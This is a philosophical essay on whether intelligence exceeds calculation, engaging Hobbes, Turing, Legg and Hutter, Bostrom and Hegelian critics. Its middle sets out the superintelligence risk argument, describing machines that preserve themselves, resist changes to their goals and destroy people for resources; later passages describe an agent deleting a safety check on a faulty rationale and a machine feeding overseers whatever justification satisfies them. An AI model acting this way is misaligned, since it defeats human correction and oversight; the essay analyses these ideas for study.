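# Is intelligence more than calculation? Objections from life, embodiment and meaning to arguments about superintelligence

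## The superintelligence argument and what it means by intelligence

According to the superintelligence argument, people could build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and it might destroy humanity while pursuing some goal. Proponents of the argument treat intelligence as skill at reaching goals, no matter what kind of thing has it. Critics who draw on the German philosophers Hegel and Heidegger and their successors reply that intelligence belongs to living, embodied beings who share a culture, and that calculation is at most a part of it.

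In this dispute, calculation means producing results by operations that don't require any understanding of what they are about. A child who does long division by rote calculates, and so does a supermarket till. Both sides agree that machines can calculate. They disagree about how much of intelligence is calculation and, separately, about whether the answer affects the danger from superintelligence.

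### Thinking as reckoning

The idea that reasoning is a kind of arithmetic is about three centuries older than the electronic computer. In *Leviathan* (1651, Part I, chapter 5), Thomas Hobbes wrote that reason is "nothing but Reckoning". By reckoning he meant adding and subtracting, which he applied to more than numbers. A logician adds two names to make an affirmation, two affirmations to make a syllogism, and many syllogisms to make a demonstration. A lawyer adds laws to facts to find what is right and wrong. Hobbes concluded that reason has no use where there is nothing to add or subtract.

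Hobbes's slogan makes him sound closer to the view that intelligence is calculation than he was. His reasoner adds up the consequences of names "agreed upon". He thought philosophers who skip the definitions end up in absurdity, and he compared them to people who do accounts without knowing the value of the number words. When two reckoners disagree, they need an arbitrator whom both accept, because no single person's reason makes a conclusion certain. *Reason as Reckoning* (2008), an article in *Hobbes Studies*, argues that in *Leviathan*, unlike in his *De Corpore*, reckoning concerns how propositions connect the facts and actions they refer to. So Hobbes's reckoning assumes words that the reckoner understands and other speakers who share them.

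Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz endorsed Hobbes's equation of reasoning with calculation as a young man and tried to put it into practice. He planned a notation with a sign for every basic concept, so that people could check an inference the way they check a sum. Two philosophers who disagreed would say "let us calculate". He never completed the notation, but his plan departs from Hobbes in that the right signs would have let people reason by manipulating them without thinking about what they mean.

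Alan Turing gave an exact definition of calculation in 1936, in *On Computable Numbers*. His machine is an imaginary device with a paper tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state and scanned symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. If the tape holds a row of four strokes and the head starts on the first, two rules are enough to add one. When the head scans a stroke, it moves right and the machine stays in the same state; when it scans a blank, it writes a stroke and the machine stops. The machine turns four strokes into five, although its rules don't refer to numbers. Turing then proved that a single universal machine can imitate any other if the other's table is written on its tape, which is the principle of the programmable computer. In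 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of how well one could pass for a person in typed conversation.

Functionalism, a theory of mind that Hilary Putnam and others developed in the 1960s, gave this way of thinking its philosophical form. Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. Pain, for example, is the state that injury tends to cause and that in turn tends to cause wincing, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. Nerve cells play that role in people, but if something else played it in an octopus or a computer, the octopus or the computer would be in pain too. The superintelligence argument doesn't depend on functionalism, at least not straightforwardly, because functionalism is a theory of what it takes to have a mind, and the argument only needs a machine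 that gets things done.

### The machines in question

Early researchers worked close to the Turing picture. In symbolic AI, also called good old-fashioned AI, programmers wrote explicit rules over symbols, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis." These programs tended to fail in situations the rules didn't cover. Instead of explicit rules, a neural network has many simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over millions of examples, to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones.

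A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment, which is a word or part of one. Its makers first train it to predict large amounts of human writing. They then train it further to produce answers that people rate highly or that pass a program's checks, such as whether code runs. To produce text, the system picks a fragment, appends it and repeats. A tool-using agent is a language model run in a loop with a program that carries out the model's commands, such as searching the web or running code, and feeds the results back in as text. In the autumn of 2026, the strongest agents work for hours at a time on software, computer security and research mathematics, with people still setting the direction. Each step is calculation, using arithmetic that a patient clerk could do on paper without knowing what the text was about.

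### Three definitions

Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the modern form of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and Chalmers starts from this definition in *The Singularity* (2010). Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also held that humanity's survival depended on building one early, and guessed that the first would contain vast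 artificial neural circuitry. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, names Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among later defenders of the hypothesis.

Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to turn the idea of superintelligence into an argument about risk, defines a superintelligence (in the wording that Wikipedia quotes) as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of people "in virtually all domains of interest". The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. He uses "intelligence" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes it as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. An older definition of his, quoted in the draft chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, required more, including "general wisdom and social skills". The two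 definitions don't obviously coincide, since someone could be superb at planning and have no wisdom, if wisdom includes knowing what is worth planning for.

The same chapter questions whether there is a single scale on which a superintelligence could rank above us. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit different lives, and if intelligence is defined loosely enough as pursuing goals, even a thermostat qualifies. This is a fair criticism of loose talk about intelligence, but it weakens the risk argument only a little. That argument could hold without a single scale, as long as a machine were better than people at the particular skills that give control over events, such as engineering, strategy and persuasion.

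Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply the scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, the agent takes an action at each turn, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and what earns reward differs from one environment to the next. In one of their examples, the agent can choose only "up" or "down", and in round *k* it gets a reward of 2<sup>−k</sup> if its choice differs from its previous one. An agent that alternates collects all the available reward, one that flips a coin collects about half, and one that always chooses "up" gets nothing.

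The score of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- π (pi) is the agent: strictly, a rule that gives the probability of each next action in view of everything that has happened so far;
- μ (mu) is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1;
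- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on some fixed reference computer;
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight that the environment gets, which halves with every extra bit of complexity;
- Σ means that one adds up the weighted results over all the environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weighting applies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but answering 58 would not earn credit on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want agents that bet on simple patterns to do well on average.

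In a simple example, the sum covers only two environments. One has a complexity of 2 bits, so its weight is 1/4, and the other has a complexity of 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8.

| | Weight | Score of agent A | Weighted | Score of agent B | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 (2 bits) | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Environment 2 (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.125 |
| Total | | | 0.25 | | 0.25 |

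The two agents score as equally intelligent, but A is good at the simple task and poor at the harder one, while B is middling at the first and perfect at the second. That difference would matter to anyone choosing between them for a job. The tie also depends on the weights. Swapping the complexities lowers A's score to 0.20 and raises B's to about 0.31. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the reference computer shifts complexities by no more than a constant, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But when scores are this close, a shift of one bit in each environment's complexity is enough to reverse a ranking.

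The measure gives more sensible results when agents differ greatly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it does superbly in one complex environment and is useless in nearly all others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher. The top score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected reward. Nobody could build it. No general method can compute complexity in this sense, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to get a practical test out of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance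 in decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula.

The formula has no term for a body, for being alive, or for anything meaning something to the agent, and critics of calculation find these omissions more telling than what it includes. It treats a body only as a channel for signals. The agent's goal comes from outside, in the form of reward. Legg and Hutter concede that placing reward in the environment is a convenience. Strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in people that interpretation is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. They leave it in the environment partly because an agent with full control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever. They call their general approach "unabashedly functional", meaning that what counts is how well something works.

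### The argument in four premises

With intelligence understood this way, the case for danger comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines can come to far exceed humans at reaching goals across most domains (the ability premise).
2. High ability can go together with almost any final goal (the independence premise, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis).
3. Most final goals make survival and resources useful (the shared-means premise, or instrumental convergence).
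4. Builders may fail to give a very able machine goals compatible with human survival (the misdirection premise).

Therefore a superintelligent machine could cause human extinction, or something close to it, without anyone intending it. How likely this is depends on how likely the first and fourth premises are to come true, and people who accept the whole argument still disagree enormously about that.

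Good's explosion is one route to the ability premise. A slower climb would serve just as well.

According to the independence premise, high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom imagines a very able machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi. He allows a few exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His defence of the premise relies on a narrow definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. The argument could also work with a weaker premise, that high ability can be combined with some goals whose pursuit would be disastrous. To refute that premise, a critic would have to rule out all such disastrous combinations, not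 just a machine that counts sand.

The third premise explains why a machine that counts sand could be a threat. A machine whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has reason to resist changes to its final goals, improve its own reasoning, and acquire better technology and more resources. A modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, because a machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking the count forever if doing so used up nothing it valued. Bostrom also attaches conditions to this premise: acquiring more may not be worthwhile for a machine that has no easy way to expand or has rivals of similar power. But he argues that a machine calculating pi that cooperates with people to get more digits would destroy them once it expected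 that to yield more.

The fourth premise concerns the people who build the system. Bostrom notes that a goal a superintelligence could have may still be hard to install, and he thinks a machine devoted to pi is probably easier to build than one devoted to human welfare. Russell has given a reason why a slightly wrong goal could be harmful. In a reply that appears in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, he observes that a system optimising some quantities will often push the ones its objective leaves out to extreme values. If a factory's objective covers output and cost but omits the river next door, the cheapest plan may well poison the river. The MIRI essay adds a case from 2012, when defective code in the trading algorithms of the firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in forty-five minutes. The algorithms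 were good at what they did, but it was not what the programmers wanted. The case shows misdirection only in a narrow system that people could switch off, not how a far more able one would behave.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) found only two explicit theses in Bostrom's paper, independence and shared means, and a third that he left implicit. The fuller list is useful because each premise rules out a different way the danger could be avoided. If the ability premise is false, the machine is too weak to matter. If independence is false, a sufficiently intelligent machine might arrive at decent goals whatever its builders did. If shared means is false, a misdirected machine may harmlessly produce digits, and if misdirection is false, the builders give the machine the right goals.

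### What a machine does and what it is

None of the four premises mentions calculation, so the claim that intelligence is more than calculation does not directly contradict any of them. A critic who establishes that claim still needs a further step to challenge the conclusion about danger.

What that step requires depends on the kind of claim the critic is making. The claim may be about performance, that a machine will be unable to do some observable thing, or about nature, that a machine lacks real thought, meaning or purpose, whatever it does. Deep Blue refuted one claim about performance, that no computer would beat the world chess champion. The philosopher John Searle makes a claim about nature when he denies that Deep Blue literally played chess, on the ground that it was conscious of nothing, and no chess result could refute that. MIRI replies by imagining a person trapped on a life-sized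 board, where a robotic knight steered by Deep Blue can crush them. That person will care which outcomes the computer tends to bring about, and how reliably, much more than whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

Legg and Hutter treat understanding the same way. Their measure already captures any understanding that affects measurable performance, and they consider any other kind to be of no practical concern. They apply this even to a machine that only looks up prepared answers in a table, a case the philosopher Ned Block devised to show that clever behaviour does not prove intelligence. The table would be impossibly large, but if it worked, they would count the machine as highly intelligent. Most people would feel that this misuses the word. The risk argument doesn't depend on their definition, however, because it would work equally well with "skill" in place of "intelligence"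 throughout.

A claim about nature can still bear on the argument if something connects it to performance. If only a being that understands its situation can act well in unfamiliar ones, and no machine can understand, then machines will fail at observable tasks, which would undermine the ability premise. If a thing without purposes of its own will not keep pursuing a goal when circumstances change, the shared-means premise is weaker. MIRI grants that nobody can rule out that matching human planning requires humanlike consciousness, so such connections deserve consideration. But relying on them is risky for the critic, because a machine may reach the same result in another way. Mental arithmetic was once considered a mark of intelligence, and machines came to play chess well largely through brute search, as Legg and Hutter remark.

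## Calculation, judgement and shared norms in Hegel

Hegel knew that machines could calculate. Blaise Pascal had designed one that added and subtracted, and Leibniz one that also multiplied and divided. Hegel mentions such machines twice in the *Science of Logic* (1812–1816), and both times he treats their success as a sign of how little thought calculation needs.

Hegel first mentions calculating machines at the end of a remark on number (§ 471 in the online Hegel-by-HyperText edition), where he argues against making arithmetic the main way to train young minds. He calls calculation "so much an external and therefore mechanical business" that people have been able to build machines that do it without error. He thinks this alone is enough to judge the teaching method, which he says stretches the mind on the rack to perfect it as a machine. Heidegger later extended a similar worry from pupils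 to a whole age.

Calculation is "external" in that nothing about seven and five requires us to add them rather than subtract one from the other. Hegel says we learn that 7 + 5 = 12 by counting five more ones on to the seven and then memorising the result, because the procedure "has no inner meaning" (§ 451). A debtor and a creditor are related differently, because nobody can understand what a debtor is without understanding that the debtor owes something to someone. For Hegel, genuine concepts are connected in this way, and thinking consists in following those connections.

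Hegel's reason for calling calculation thoughtless doesn't depend on what machines can do, though calculating machines confirm it. He therefore doesn't have to deny, as some critics do, that a task required intelligence as soon as a computer performs it. But a machine that followed the inner connections between concepts would count against his view.

### Logic by arithmetic

The second mention (§ 1479, or page 607 of the Cambridge translation) concerns logic. Hegel grants that numbers are suited to mechanical treatment, but he calls it "the harshest and most glaring of contradictions" to treat concepts the same way.

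Hegel's main example is Leibniz (§ 1480). As a young man, Leibniz calculated that the syllogism, an inference from two premises that share a term, has 2,048 possible combinations, of which 24 are useful. Hegel objects that this is the same operation as counting the possible throws of dice. Leibniz later found a way to do the inferences themselves by arithmetic. Redding (2026) explains this method in *Hegel, Concepts, and Computation* with the numbers 3, 6 and 12. Suppose 3 stands for "mortal", 6 for "human" and 12 for "philosopher", and one number divides another when the first concept is part of the second. Since 3 divides 6 and 6 divides 12, 3 must divide 12, so all philosophers are mortal. Someone could check this by long division without knowing what the words mean.

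Gottfried Ploucquet, who was responsible for logic at the Tübingen seminary when Hegel studied there, took the project further by turning statements into equations. In his system, "all Christians are men" equates the Christians with just those men who are Christians. With the added premise that the Jews are not Christians, the calculus produces "the Jews are not men". Because "men" now means only Christian men, the conclusion is trivial, but a reader who forgets this will find it monstrous. Hegel remarks that it did not particularly recommend the calculus to Mendelssohn, presumably the Jewish philosopher Moses Mendelssohn (§ 1481). Ploucquet boasted that teachers could use his method to drill uneducated people in the whole of logic, as they drill boys in arithmetic, and that nobody who calculated correctly need fear a mistake. Hegel thought this was the worst thing anyone could say of a discovery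 in logic.

The example shows that a calculus only keeps track of symbols and the reader has to supply their meaning, but not that every calculus will mislead as badly as Ploucquet's. Gottlob Frege's 1879 logic doesn't permit the inference from "not Christian men" to "not men", and computers are built on logic of that later kind. Redding expects that Hegel would still have put Frege in the same class as Leibniz, in which case Hegel's complaint has to be about more than bad notation.

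### Understanding and reason

Hegel criticizes a kind of thinking he calls understanding (*Verstand*), which works with fixed categories, keeps them separate, and applies them to things from outside. Reason (*Vernunft*), in his sense, dissolves these categories. It finds that each is one-sided and that the thing itself unites what understanding has separated.

Hegel gives several examples in § 1450. Someone has painted a wall blue, so the wall is blue. But if someone has also painted over it in yellow, the wall may be green. The planets gravitate towards the sun, from which it follows that they fall into it, but they don't. People are social, from which one can deduce that citizens should own everything in common. But people are also individuals, and if one pursues that just as single-mindedly, the state dissolves, as Hegel thought had happened to the Holy Roman Empire. Each inference is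 correct, but a real thing has indefinitely many properties, and the form of the inference doesn't determine which one the reasoner should start from.

A logician would answer that the premises are at fault. Not every wall someone has painted blue is blue, so the premise should add "unless someone has painted over it". Hegel anticipates this answer but does not blame the content, because he thinks the form itself forces the reasoner to pick out a single property.

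The planets are his weakest case. Newton's equations include both the pull of the sun and the planet's own motion, and solving them gives an orbit. Calculation can therefore combine considerations that point in opposite directions, if someone has expressed them in a common measure. It is much less clear what the common measure of sociality and individuality would be. Newton also didn't work out by calculation what to put into the equations. But this is a weaker objection to machines than it used to be, because a neural network learns in training many of the features that programmers once had to specify.

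*Thought Flow Nets* (2021) tries to build Hegel's movement of thought into a program. It takes three "moments" from him: understanding settles on a view, the dialectical moment turns the view into its own negation because it is one-sided, and the speculative moment follows. The paper implements these as a question-answering model that can revisit and refine its predictions. Hegel would presumably reply that the model revises its answers by a rule it was given, which is again an external relation. That is a fair reply about what the model is, but calculation can produce the outward pattern of stating a view and correcting it, so a critic can't treat that pattern alone as proof of reason.

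### Driving well

The positive side of Hegel's view is the concrete universal, a rule whose content depends on what people can justify to one another in the case at hand. An abstract universal is a rule with fixed content, such as "keep below fifty".

In *Hegel against the machines*, a 2023 *New Statesman* article, Jensen Suther illustrates the idea with driving. Someone who drives a car is aware of driving, and so is trying to drive well and to notice what that requires, which no list of instructions can fully specify. A good driver normally stays on their own side of a solid white line, but crosses it to get round a cyclist who has fallen in the road, and could explain why to a passenger or an oncoming driver. Suther calls such a rule universal because other people have to share it, and concrete because its content always depends on what a person can justify "here and now". He offers it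 as a middle way between two mistakes. Symbolic AI treated skill as obedience to explicit rules. Hubert Dreyfus, its best-known philosophical critic, described skilled action as orderly behaviour without rules, and Suther asks how anyone could then tell driving well from stalling the engine.

His second example is a moral choice between going to your ailing father and helping your closest friend study for an exam that could change their life. Suther says that people facing this decision judge what they can justify to themselves and to those around them in a situation that is new to them. In his view, they do not use a "predictive calculus" to work out what most people would be most likely to do.

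Suther is right about how people deliberate. If I went to my friend and my father asked why, "most people would have" would be a poor answer. But Suther compares how people reason with how engineers train a language model, and these are different sorts of thing. A model trained to predict text does not answer the question about the father with a report of what most people would do. Its answer may include a question about how ill he is, a reminder that the friend could sit the exam again, and a suggestion to visit after the study session. Suther can deny that this is really judgement, but that is a claim about the model's nature. To make it a claim about performance, he would have to show that the model's advice is harder to justify than a person's, and he doesn't try. His driving example is risky for him in the same way, since companies now run driverless taxis in several cities.

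Suther calls the threat of the singularity "fantastical" and says that the sapient machines in takeover stories have little to do with the formal and probabilistic models behind today's AI. This argument fails as it stands, because the superintelligence argument requires only a capable machine, not a sapient one. Suther is more worried about existing technology, which learns from the data of an anxious and often violent society. He argues separately that only living organisms can be intelligent.

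### Thought as something people do together

If Suther's driver were alone on an island, with nobody to object or agree, it would be hard to say what made one way of driving correct, except that it seemed correct to the driver. Hegel's word for the setting that makes being correct different from seeming correct is *Geist*, translated as "spirit" or "mind". Suther rejects the popular reading of Geist as a cosmic mind that expresses itself as the material universe. Redding thinks Geist exists in communal practices that have a history and that natural human beings carry on.

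Saying certain words counts as making a promise only because a community treats the speaker as having taken on an obligation, and criticises those who break it. On this reading, Hegel claims that judgements and concepts work the same way. When someone calls something a house, or a good house, others can challenge the claim.

Redding takes the example of a house from Hegel. People can dispute the judgement "This house is good". Hegel concludes from such disputes that judging is something people can do well or badly, whereas many philosophers conclude that value judgements aren't objective. When someone challenges the judgement, the speaker has to supply a middle term, as in "This house, constituted in such and such a way, is good", which is already a syllogism and also gives a reason. The standard can change too. People usually judge a new house by the houses they admire, but occasionally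 a new one is so good that they start to judge the old ones by it.

All this depends on recognition (*Anerkennung*), in which each party treats the other as someone who can hold themselves to shared norms and question them. Redding traces the idea to Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who held that people become self-determining when other rational beings summon them to act. Parents do something similar when they ask a two-year-old why she hit her brother, well before she can give a proper answer.

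Redding thinks calculation still has a part to play in thought. On his reading, Hegel attacks the idea that calculation is all there is to thought. Redding compares its role to a problem in Greek music theory. An octave is a ratio of 2 to 1, and the note exactly halfway up it (by ratio) would be at the square root of 2, about 1.414, which no fraction of whole numbers equals. The Greeks worked with two fractions on either side of it, the arithmetic mean, 3/2, and the harmonic mean, 4/3. Redding suggests that computational processes relate to conceptual thinking in a similar way, as imperfect stand-ins for something that nobody can carry out directly.

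The analogy is better than it first looks. The arithmetic and harmonic means of 3/2 and 4/3 are 17/12 and 24/17, or about 1.4167 and 1.4118. Repeating the step gives fractions that get closer and closer to the square root of 2. They never equal it, but they come close enough for tuning an instrument. The awkward consequence is that if calculation stood in the same relation to thought, thought would not reduce to calculation, but the difference would not matter in practice.

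The American philosopher Robert Brandom has turned this side of Hegel into a theory of meaning. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it doesn't have the concept, because it infers nothing from its squawk. The person knows that a red thing is coloured and not green, and can say why they believe the thing is red. For Brandom, the meaning of a claim consists in what follows from it, what would support it and what it rules out.

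The network exists because people keep track of one another. If Ana says that the bridge is closed, her listeners take her to be committed to what follows from that claim, such as that the bus won't come that way. They may also ask whether she is entitled to the claim. If she read it on a sign, she probably is, and others may then repeat it on her authority. If she sets off to drive across the bridge an hour later, they will want to know what has changed. Brandom calls this scorekeeping, and in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019) he reads Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* along these lines.

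Brandom's test does not depend on what a thinker is made of, and it no longer separates people from machines as clearly as the parrot example suggests. A language model will say that a red thing is coloured and can't be green all over, and will usually offer evidence if asked. It can also work out what follows from a claim. These abilities do not settle whether it is *committed* to anything.

### Can a mechanism acknowledge a truth?

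A 2023 essay in The Point, an American magazine, gives one reason for saying no. It doesn't rest on Hegel, but it also makes thinking a matter of answering to a norm, in this case truth. To think, it argues, is to be open to being right or wrong. Nobody can knowingly think both that Alan Turing is alive and that he is not, because the world can't be that way. This differs from a psychological limit, such as our difficulty in remembering phone numbers. An engineer could build a computer that never outputs a statement together with its denial, but it would conform to the law of noncontradiction because its mechanism left it no alternative. A thinker freely acknowledges that the contradiction can't be true, in the sense that the judgement rests only on the considerations in its favour. The essay concludes that explanation by mechanism and explanation by such considerations are "mutually exclusive",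 so machines will not think, however complex their tasks become.

The obvious difficulty is that the brain works mechanically too. Neurons fire because of chemistry and electric charge, whether or not the resulting thought is true. If a mechanical explanation rules out an explanation by reasons, then a complete neuroscience would show that nobody has ever thought anything. If it doesn't rule one out for us, we would need a further argument that it does for machines.

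In ordinary life, we can explain the same action by a person's reasons and by a physical mechanism. Suppose that a juror votes to acquit because the alibi held up. A physiologist who described what happened in her brain would not have shown that the alibi was irrelevant. But if the physiologist found that a drug had made her vote to acquit everyone, the alibi would no longer explain her vote, because she would have voted the same way if it had collapsed. A mechanism undermines the explanation by reasons only if it makes her insensitive to reasons. Donald Davidson went further in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a good reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on differs from such a reason because it is also a cause of the action.

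The essay in The Point has an answer. It grants that thinkers are material and that thought has material preconditions, and denies only that everything material is the kind of thing someone can design. The machine's fault would then be that its mechanism is "specified and implemented by a designer". This description fits a program with a rule against contradictions, but it fits a neural network badly. Nobody specifies the weights of a language model one by one, and the essay itself mentions a network that could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, although researchers had not known there was a difference to find. Language models also contradict themselves fairly often, so whatever keeps them consistent the rest of the time isn't a mechanism that makes contradiction impossible.

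A defender could fall back on the view that sensitivity to reasons is not enough, since a thermostat is sensitive to temperature but acknowledges nothing. I think this is right, and it leads back to Hegel and Brandom's question of what else a thing must do to count as acknowledging a reason. A plausible answer is that it must treat its own claims as open to correction and correct them because the objection is good. If so, a designed mechanism does not disqualify a machine, and whether the machine acknowledges reasons depends on what it does with objections.

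The essay deliberately limits its claim to the nature of thought and makes no claim about the danger of AI. It warns against basing arguments on AI's present failures, recalling that Dreyfus mocked a computer for losing at chess to a ten-year-old not long before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Its view of thought is therefore compatible with machines that outperform us at every task.

### Hegelians who expect machine minds

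If thinking is something a community does, and Hegel's account doesn't specify what its members must be made of, then the account may support the possibility of machine intelligence. The philosopher Reza Negarestani takes this line in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). He agrees with the functionalists that a mind is what it does, but the functions he means are social, such as making claims and answering for them, and not just causal roles inside one head. He imagines an automaton, adds abilities to it step by step, and argues that it can't have full concepts until it shares a language with others. On this view, the idea of a single machine becoming intelligent by itself in a laboratory is confused, but the idea of a community of machines that reason with one another is not. According to *Philosophy in the Light of AI*, the philosopher Yuk Hui has also pointed to an affinity between Hegel's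 absolute spirit and AI.

Sheikholeslam and Rezaee (2026), in *Logic after Human*, make the much bolder claim that Hegel's system permits machine consciousness and even makes the singularity a "dialectical necessity". Their best argument is that life and reason, for Hegel, are processes rather than biological substances. A living thing maintains itself through its own activity, and a self-conscious one relates to itself in thought. Cyberneticists have described systems with feedback that produce and regulate themselves in a similar way. Sheikholeslam and Rezaee therefore argue that one can't dismiss an artificial system that organises and modifies itself merely because it isn't biological.

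This is reasonable, but it relies on a similarity of structure, and such similarities are easy to find, since even a central heating system has feedback. Their other arguments are weaker. They appeal to Hegel's principle that a change of quantity can become a change of quality, as when water cools by degrees and then freezes, and suggest that data and computing power might accumulate until they turn into rationality. But the principle doesn't say which quantities have such a threshold. A heap of sand can keep growing and still be a heap of sand. They write only that the accumulation "may eventually" produce the leap, not that it must. They also appeal to the indeterminacy that quantum physics finds in matter. But the clerk who works through a language model's arithmetic on paper doesn't need quantum indeterminacy, so that can't be what would make the model think.

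Accepting these Hegelian views would not make anyone safer from superintelligence. Denying that machines can reason does not refute any of the argument's four premises, and affirming it adds a further worry. *Hegel and the AI Mind* (2025), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, asks whether more capable AIs might "introspect their way to freedom". If a higher intelligence always pursues freedom, its builders could not give it any goal they liked and expect the goal to last. That would count against the independence premise, but it would not be reassuring, because a safe goal might not last either.

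### Taking part in norms, or copying their traces

*The Hegel Test* (2026), an article in *Philosophy & Social Criticism*, proposes measuring machines against a high point of human intelligence, and nominates Hegel's own philosophy. The obvious problem is that most people would fail. A language model, however, has probably been trained on the *Science of Logic* and a good deal of commentary on it, and could produce many Hegelian paragraphs. The examiner would still have to decide whether the machine was reasoning in Hegel's sense or repeating what was in its training data.

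The same doubt applies to everything a language model writes. The model learns from the traces people leave when they hold one another to norms, such as court judgments, book reviews, arguments on internet forums and a teacher's corrections in the margin. *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, an essay that draws on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, quotes Paul Hoard, who describes what answers us when we question a chatbot as "knowledge without a subject", meaning that the reply expresses established knowledge but no one is there to vouch for it.

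This is partly right, most clearly about the first stage of training. A model trained only to predict text learns what people do say rather than what they ought to say, so it learns any mistake that is common in the text. Later training on ratings and checks weakens the point somewhat, because it corrects the model by a standard. However, a dog in obedience class is also corrected by a standard, and this doesn't make it a participant in the norms of obedience.

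Software firms now see cases like this one. An agent deletes a safety check from a program, and when a human reviewer asks why, it replies that another function already performs the check. The reviewer points out that the other function runs too late, and the agent agrees, restores the line and adds a test. Outwardly, this is the giving and asking for reasons. The agent made a claim, the reviewer challenged its entitlement to that claim, and the agent withdrew it in response to a good objection. "Reproduction of traces" is an inadequate description of this exchange, since no earlier text contained this program or this mistake.

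Yet people do not hold the agent itself to account. If the deleted check had cost a customer money, the customer would have complained to the firm, not to the agent. People might then trust the agent less, but only as they would an unreliable product, not as they would a careless colleague. The agent may not even remember the episode in its next task. It makes moves in the practice, but other people are responsible for the commitments that follow. By Brandom's standard this is at most half of taking part, because participants hold one another to account.

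This could change, and not only through better engineering. Redding observes that the family brings infants, who start as products of nature, into spirit. Adults treat a child as answerable before she is, and she becomes answerable partly because they do. People could begin to treat machines in that way, but I think nobody knows whether the machines would then become answerable or just keep sounding as if they were. Hegel's account explains why looking inside the machine might not settle the question, because participation is a relation between the machine and everyone else.

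The danger from a very able machine doesn't depend on the answer. A confidence trickster knows what his victims will accept as a good reason, which references will reassure them and when an apology will work. He has learned this from the practice of honest people, but he doesn't consider himself bound by it. A machine that has learned a culture's norms only as patterns in what people say could be in the same position. It would be able to predict which justification will satisfy the person in charge, and whether that justification was true would affect its choice only as far as its goal required.

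## Must an intelligent being be alive?

Suther's second argument against machine intelligence would apply even to a machine that took full part in giving and asking for reasons. He claims that intelligence begins with life, because only living things have purposes of their own. A corkscrew has a purpose only because people want to open bottles, so its purpose is external. If people disappeared, it would be a bit of bent metal, whereas a fox would go on hunting. An internal purpose, like the fox's, comes from a thing's own self-maintenance, without a designer or user to supply it.

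### Kant's tree and Hegel's lack

The distinction goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant noticed that reindeer suit the people of Lapland well because they are easy to tame, pull sleighs, and live on dry moss they scrape out from under the snow. He refused to conclude that reindeer exist for the sake of Laplanders, since he saw no reason why people had to live there at all. Usefulness to something else is external, and doesn't by itself prove that nature had a purpose.

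Kant thought a tree was different, because it is "both cause and effect of itself". It produces other trees of its kind, and it grows by turning raw matter into its own material. Its parts also depend on one another to survive, since the tree produces its leaves but will die if it loses them too often.

Kant says that the parts of what he calls a natural purpose must exist for the sake of the whole and must also produce one another. A watch meets only the first condition. Each wheel is there for the sake of the others, as each organ is in an animal, but one wheel doesn't make another, and a watch can't replace a missing part or repair itself.

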